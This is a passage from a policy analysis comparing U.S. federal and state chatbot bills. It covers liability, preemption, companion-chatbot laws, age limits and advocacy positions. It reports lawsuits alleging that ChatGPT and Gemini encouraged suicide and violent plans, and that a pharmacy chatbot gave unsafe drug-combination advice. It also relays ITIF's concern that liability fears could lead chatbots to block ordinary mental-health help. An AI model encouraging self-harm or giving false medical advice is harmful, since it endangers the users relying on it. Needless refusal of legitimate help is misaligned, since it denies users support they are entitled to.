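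Some comparisons would be harder, such as the remedies for a data violation. A5607 apparently gives a user $5,000, while a federal judge could award anything up to $10,000, so which is more protective depends on the judge. Ruth could probably still use the New Jersey remedy, because the Act preserves rights to sue under other laws, but a provider could argue otherwise.

Erich Mische of SAVE, a suicide prevention group, cited the protection of state laws as one reason for endorsing the Act (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans’ Privacy*, 2026).

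### The president's order and the FTC's theory

The Trump administration has been trying to limit state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

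The order asked White House advisers to propose a national law that would override state AI laws, but told them to exempt state laws on child safety. The exemption applies to the proposal, not to the task force's lawsuits, and does not mention product liability. It would also fit A5607 poorly, because most of that bill's rules protect adults as well as children.

EPIC's executive director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He is right that an executive order cannot repeal a statute. To block a state law, the administration has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law, or persuade Congress to act. But a lawsuit can pressure a state before a judge rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 while suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were pending. EPIC said the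 new version removed important safety and testing requirements. The suits may not have been the only reason for the change, since Colorado legislators had amended the law before.

In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's wherever they conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. Yet the People-First Chatbot Act would let the FTC decide how companies test chatbots for suicide risk. State officials and individuals could sue if the FTC did not, but they could not replace the FTC's tests with better ones.

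### What Congress has considered

Congress can override state AI laws but has not agreed to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

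Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which later endorsed Foushee's bill, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and traded away child safety and consumer protection laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* also quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who wanted states to keep leading.

Obernolte and Trahan's next bill, the FRONTIER Act, is much narrower. It covers developers of the largest AI models and would stop states from adding new duties in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a catastrophic risk involves at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill preserves laws protecting minors and laws that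 apply generally, which should include ordinary product liability.

A5607's liability clause applies only to chatbots, so it might not qualify for the exemption for general laws. It probably would not need that exemption, because liability for one user's injury is outside the three areas. A monthly check for suicide risk probably would not need it either, for the same reason. In November Trahan released a new outline that would also let states keep more protective laws in those areas, but she has not yet released the full text.

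### The argument for a single rule

The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* counted around 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures in 2026, 16 of which became law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* warned that differences in the bills' definitions and duties could mean the same tool falls under one state's law but not another's. A company with a few employees might have to compare dozens of laws before offering a chatbot nationally.

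A single rule would also help users. Ruth, who lives in Newark and works in Manhattan, would have the same rights in both states, and no court would have to decide which state's law applied to her conversation.

The technology trade group CCIA opposed Maryland's companion chatbot bill. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including some $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in estimating what differing state chatbot rules would cost.

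The People-First Chatbot Act would give companies the same minimum duties everywhere, but they might still face stricter ones in New Jersey, so they would not have a single rule to follow. EPIC can reasonably answer that the value of a uniform rule depends on what it requires, and that Congress had passed no general chatbot law while states were enacting theirs. But a federal minimum does little for a small company whose main problem is keeping track of fifty state legislatures.

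### Still in committee

The House sent H.R. 9619 to its Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and wtfvote.us' *To require artificial intelligence chatbot providers to provide data privacy and security* lists no later action. Other bills got further, but Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. A week after Foushee introduced H.R. 9619, Republican Mariannette Miller-Meeks introduced a rival bill, the *Conversational AI Services Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which went to the same committee.

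Foushee's bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and she would have to reintroduce it. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will then control both chambers, which should improve the bill's chances. The bill also has some support outside the usual coalition, including from the American Federation of Teachers, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Bria, an AI company.

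The Act would still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump could veto it. He has demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, while the Act would add federal duties and keep the stricter state ones. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan compromise. Foushee's bill probably needs one too, and Republicans could ask her to give up Section 7 in return for their votes.

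## Chatbot bills built on other templates

Most state legislators who want to regulate chatbots have not used EPIC's model. Legislators in 37 states had introduced about 126 chatbot bills by November 2026, according to the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank in Washington. In the forum's earlier count of 98 bills, Democrats had introduced 53% and Republicans 46%. About half of the year's bills dealt specifically with companion chatbots.

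Companion bills have also become law far more often. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that 12 states had passed such laws by September, while CFA had reported no enactment of the People-First Chatbot Bill by July. All 12 laws require companies to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to crisis services. The People-First bill has no express rule of this kind and relies on the attorney general's rules and the threat of liability. A state that adopted it alone might therefore have to wait for a safeguard that California and New York already require.

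### Eleven definitions

In February the Future of Privacy Forum sorted the definitions in these bills into eleven groups. Five cover chatbots in general, three cover companion chatbots and three cover mental health chatbots. Each group would probably cover some products that others don't.

| Definition | Example | A product it would cover | A product it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any automated system that simulates conversation | Vermont H.784 | A bot that picks replies from a script | Software that does not converse |
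| The same, but only if it uses AI | New York S 5668 | A pharmacy's AI chatbot | The scripted bot |
| Takes open-ended questions and gives answers that are not predetermined | Iowa HSB 611 | ChatGPT | A bot limited to one narrow topic |
| Open to the public, with many exemptions | Hawaii SB 3001, early version | A general chatbot with its own website | A chatbot built into another service |
| Human-like, likely to attract minors, and with at least a million monthly users | Utah HB 286 | A very popular role-play app | A companion app with 50,000 users |
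| Capable of a social relationship | California SB 243 | An assistant that can also act as a friend | A customer-service bot |
| Remembers users, asks unprompted questions and discusses personal matters | New York's companion law | An app that asks how a user's divorce is going | A companion that forgets every conversation |
| Designed or marketed for relationships | The federal GUARD Act | An app sold as a virtual girlfriend | An assistant that people befriend anyway |
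| Any AI used to provide therapy | Illinois HB 1806 | Therapy software that never chats with patients | A companion that offers only friendship |
| Designed to provide counselling | Alabama HB 324 | An app sold as help for anxiety | A general chatbot that people use as a therapist |
| Talks like a therapist and leads users to believe they are getting treatment | Pennsylvania HB 2100 | A role-play character posing as a psychologist | A scripted questionnaire |

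The People-First bill belongs to the first and broadest group. The federal version is closer to the third, because it exempts chatbots that cannot respond outside a narrow purpose.

Exemptions are hard to apply when a chatbot has several uses. A pharmacy might use its chatbot for customer service, but the same chatbot could spend half an hour discussing a customer's fear of losing her job. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, many bills don't specify whether an exemption depends on a chatbot's primary purpose.

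A detailed definition can also be easy to avoid. New York's definition covers only chatbots with all three listed behaviours, so a company could escape the law by stopping its companion from asking unprompted questions. Users might benefit from that change, but the chatbot could still remember personal details and discuss them at length.

### California's and New York's companion laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), on 13 October 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes it as the first companion chatbot law with protections tailored to minors.

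California's SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human, according to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243* (2025). When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must make that disclosure regardless, remind the user to take breaks and prevent sexually explicit material. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

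Both adults and minors can sue. According to *Client Insight*, a summary by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, anyone who suffers an "injury in fact" from a violation can recover legal fees plus the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The corresponding amount in the People-First bill's data rules is $5,000.

SB 243 has no general defence for careful companies, but it makes a company liable only if it breaks one of the law's rules. Suppose Ruth lives in California and tells a companion app that she is thinking of suicide. The app does not mention a crisis line, and she is later injured in an attempt. If the company had no protocol, she could sue under SB 243, but she would have to prove that the lack of a protocol caused her injury. If the company had a sound protocol and the software failed to recognise her message, she might have no claim under SB 243. The People-First bill,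 read literally, would still make the company liable if its chatbot had caused the injury.

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires a companion chatbot to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, both at the start, though not more than once a day, and every three hours while the conversation continues. The People-First bill requires the notice every hour.

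The New York law protects adults and minors equally. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so users cannot sue under it. A company that made reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts would comply with the detection rule even if it missed someone, but reasonable efforts would not excuse failing to give a required notice.

Neither law stops a company from using people's conversations to choose advertisements, which was one of EPIC's main reasons for writing a bill. Legislators in both states have since focused on minors. The California Senate voted 39 to 0 for another children's safety bill, according to *SB 1119* (2026) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) recorded in August that New York legislators had passed a bill against chatbot features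 considered unsafe for minors.

### Keeping minors off companion chatbots

The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative think tank in Washington, wants to keep everyone under 18 off companion chatbots. Chloe Lawrence, a policy analyst there, presented its model bill in *Model Legislation* on 29 October 2025. Lawrence argued that parents cannot find and block every way to reach a companion chatbot, so companies should have to check ages themselves. The companies would have to delete the identifying information once a user had gained access.

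The model bill targets companion chatbots, not what Lawrence calls "multipurpose chatbots like ChatGPT or Grok". But it defines companions by their features, including human-like traits, features that encourage engagement, and unprompted messages. The people who sued OpenAI in November 2025 said GPT-4o had some of these features, so a court might decide that some versions of ChatGPT fit the definition.

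Parents could sue on behalf of their children, and EPPC recommends $10,000 per violation. A state attorney general could also sue. The bill would invalidate a minor's contract with the company, which could stop the company from relying on its terms of service in court. It requires "reasonable" age checks, so a company could probably defend itself by showing that its method was sound, even if a determined 16-year-old got past it. Adults would have to prove their age to use a companion chatbot, but the bill would not protect them from a harmful one.

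EPPC expects companies to challenge such a law under the First Amendment. In response, it relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography websites. The case is a good precedent for age checks on erotic chatbots but a weaker one for a ban on all companions, because the Court's reasoning depended on material that states may lawfully keep from children. A 15-year-old discussing a murder mystery with a fictional detective, for example, is not viewing pornography. EPPC would reply that its bill regulates addictive features, whatever the conversation is about.

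According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. A company could still keep teenage users by making its product safer, which the EPPC bill would not allow. Character.AI went further than Connecticut requires and announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 from 25 November 2025.

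### The bills Google supported

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska closely resembled Oregon's SB 1546. Oregon's law lets users sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The six bills required similar notices and suicide safeguards but were generally easier on companies.

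Five of the six bills, all but Georgia's, exempted chatbots housed within another service. Critics feared this could exempt popular products from Meta and Google. A user might lose these bills' protections when using a chatbot inside a social media app, even if the same chatbot would be covered on its own website.

The bills also restricted lawsuits, and the strictest allowed only the attorney general to enforce them. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, warned that some attorneys general might not have enough staff or money for enforcement. Several bills made it easier for companies to avoid the extra rules for minors. Arizona's applied them only to an "account holder who is a minor", which could leave out a child using a chatbot without an account.

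Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska. Its representative also proposed changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing on 18 March. Google did not respond when Transformer asked about the exemptions and its part in shaping the legislation. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen a model bill but said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when discussing particular provisions with lawmakers.

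Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project described a familiar method in which technology lobbyists supply the full text of bills and use other groups to make the bills appear to have local support. The repeated wording suggests a common source, and Google clearly tried to influence at least one bill, but that does not prove that Google wrote all six. Representative Sean Camacho, who sponsored Colorado's HB 1263, told The Colorado Sun that the bill included parts of other states' measures.

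It is not unusual for an outside group to draft a bill. EPIC did so too, but it published its draft with the authors' names on the cover. A legislator who receives wording privately from a company may find it harder to explain to voters whom an exemption is meant to help.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for federal rules on chatbots and minors, including disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on gamified rewards, and protocols that pause a conversation about self-harm and direct the user to help. Those rules would address several of the complaints in the lawsuits, but they would not by themselves compensate an injured user.

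Governors signed the bills in Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho, while Arizona's governor vetoed HB 2311. Nebraska's LB 1185 stalled, but the state enacted another chatbot bill, LB 525, in April. Hawaii's SB 3001 had extensive exemptions in February, yet Tobey and colleagues found that Hawaii's law was the only one of the 12 without an exemption for business or other narrow uses. Legislators there seem to have removed at least some of the exemptions critics disliked.

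Careful companies generally face less legal risk under these laws than under the People-First bill, because many of the laws' duties require only "reasonable measures". Colorado's attorney general has proposed judging those measures partly by how well a company tests its safeguards, monitors them and fixes problems. A company with good records of that work would have a strong defense against a complaint even if something went wrong.

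### New Jersey's A5090 and A4732

Two other New Jersey bills overlap with A5607. Assemblyman Andrew Macurdy introduced A5090, the *GAI Accountability Act* (2026), on 14 May. It covers any generative AI platform open to the public, so it would apply to image generators as well as chatbots.

A company would owe $20,000 each time it failed to prevent its platform from doing something that would be a listed crime if a human did it. The crimes include murder, assault, theft by deception or extortion, endangering children, and creating child sexual abuse material. The penalty would also apply if the platform gave a user information that helped them commit one of these crimes, unless substantially similar information was publicly available elsewhere. The bill's official statement calls these harms "against children", but murder, assault and theft can have victims of any age.

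A5090 would protect bystanders more clearly than A5607, whose duty covers injuries to users. If a chatbot helped someone plan a shooting, the state could seek a penalty under A5090 even if the victims had never used the chatbot. The victims would receive nothing under the bill, because only the Attorney General can sue.

The comparison with a human criminal is a problem because Macurdy's bill does not explain how a court should find purpose in software. Murder generally requires purpose or knowledge, and helping someone commit a crime requires the purpose of promoting or facilitating it. A company could argue that its chatbot had no purpose. The court might ask what a human who gave the same answers would have intended, but the drafters could avoid the dispute by writing that test into the bill.

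The list also leaves out New Jersey's separate crime of aiding suicide. A5090 would therefore probably not cover an adult's suicide after encouragement from ChatGPT, which several of the November 2025 plaintiffs allege. It might cover a child's suicide under the crime of endangering children.

A company could avoid the penalty by proving that it had made reasonable efforts to prevent the violation. In a negligence case the plaintiff has to prove carelessness, but here the company would have to show from its own records that it had been careful. This seems a fair way to deal with secretive companies without punishing those that took proper precautions.

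A4732, Sweeney's bill on companion notices, is much narrower. It defines a companion by the same three behaviours as New York's law and would require the notice at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours.

The bill's penalty is $15,000 per violation, three times the amount in A5607. A company could therefore owe more for a missing notice under this bill than for selling a user's chat log under A5607. The bill gives users no right to sue and has no defence for reasonable efforts. It defines a user as someone who uses a companion within New Jersey, a point A5607's statement leaves open.

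### Whom each approach protects

The table compares these bills and laws with the People-First bill. Penalties that go to the state do not count as a user's right to sue.

| Bill or law | Whom it protects | Which chatbots | Can users sue? | Is care a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People-First bill | Users of all ages, with extra rules for minors | Almost all | Yes, over injuries, data and disclosures | Not for injuries |
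| California SB 243 | Users of all ages, with extra rules for known minors | Companions | Yes; actual damages or $1,000 per violation | No general defence, but companies are liable only for breaking its rules |
| New York's companion law | Users of all ages | Companions with three listed behaviours | No | Reasonable efforts satisfy the suicide rule, but not the notice rule |
| EPPC's model | Minors | Companions | Parents can sue; $10,000 per violation recommended | Probably, if the age check was reasonable |
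| Bills Google supported | Users of all ages, with extra rules for minors | Public chatbots, with many exemptions | Not under the strictest versions | Often, because many duties require only reasonable measures |
| New Jersey A5090 | Possible victims of listed crimes | Public generative AI of any kind | No | Yes, if the company proves reasonable efforts |
| New Jersey A4732 | People using companions in New Jersey | Companions with three listed behaviours | No | No |

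### The case for narrower laws

ITIF argues that policymakers should distinguish companion chatbots from general-purpose ones. A shop's chatbot poses almost no risk of emotional dependence, so rules against dependence would cost the shop money without helping its customers. ITIF praised Senator Jon Husted for dividing chatbots into tiers in his revised CHAT Act, a federal bill. ITIF read the original version as treating Siri as a companion.

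ITIF also worries that vague duties to prevent harm would lead companies to block useful conversations about mental health, eating disorders or sexuality. It cites a Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental health advice. Some of them may have no affordable therapist nearby. A company afraid of lawsuits might give adolescents only a hotline number, even when they wanted help with an ordinary bad week. The People-First bill's strict liability could give companies the same incentive.

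ITIF would require chatbots to label paid content but would not ban targeted advertisements. If a sleeping-pill company paid to reach a user, the label would tell her so, but it would not stop the provider from using what she wrote at three in the morning to choose the advertisement.

Public Knowledge, a technology policy group in Washington, is concerned about minors' freedom of expression. Its paper *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* warns that broad age limits would keep teenagers from the creative and educational uses of chatbots. The group accepts age limits on erotic chatbots but would rather companies offer minors a safer version than shut them out. This warning counts against EPPC's model, and against the People-First bill if a state required parental consent up to 18.

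Public Knowledge particularly criticises the federal GUARD Act, which it says would in effect keep minors off almost every chatbot. That may overstate the bill's reach, since the Future of Privacy Forum says the bill defines chatbots and companions separately, and ITIF describes the ban as applying to companions. Public Knowledge's better argument is that banning minors lets companies leave their products unsafe for everyone else.

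Public Knowledge's other concern is open-source software, which developers release for anyone to use and modify. A large company can survive an occasional lawsuit, but a few volunteers may not, and they have little control over what others do with their work. Public Knowledge made this argument about the AI LEAD Act, a federal product liability bill. It also applies to the People-First bill, whose liability rule makes no exception for volunteers. Public Knowledge would hold responsible the companies that alter an AI model in harmful ways and offer it to the public.

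Yet Public Knowledge agrees with EPIC that companies should answer for harm to "any user, not just kids". The lawsuits support that view, since the seven filed in November 2025 all concerned ChatGPT and mostly involved adults. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports that a father sued Google in March 2026 over his son's suicide. He alleged that Gemini, a general-purpose chatbot, had encouraged the suicide and earlier plans to attack a large number of people. A law that covered only minors on companion apps would exclude most of these cases. It would probably also exclude the case of Adam Raine, who was a minor but used ChatGPT.

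Lawsuits are an imperfect guide to who is being harmed, because allegations aren't proof and many injured people never sue. Children also feature more heavily in some counts, such as the Future of Privacy Forum's, in which parents had brought most of the 13 cases on behalf of minors. Even so, there is enough evidence of risk to adults that a law limited to children is hard to justify.

The case for covering every chatbot is weaker. None of these suits concerns a bot that tracks parcels or rebooks flights, and legislators could exempt such tools while still covering ChatGPT and Gemini. But a narrow tool can be dangerous without acting like a friend. Ruth broke her hip because a pharmacy chatbot, which covered only one subject, wrongly told her she could safely combine two drugs.
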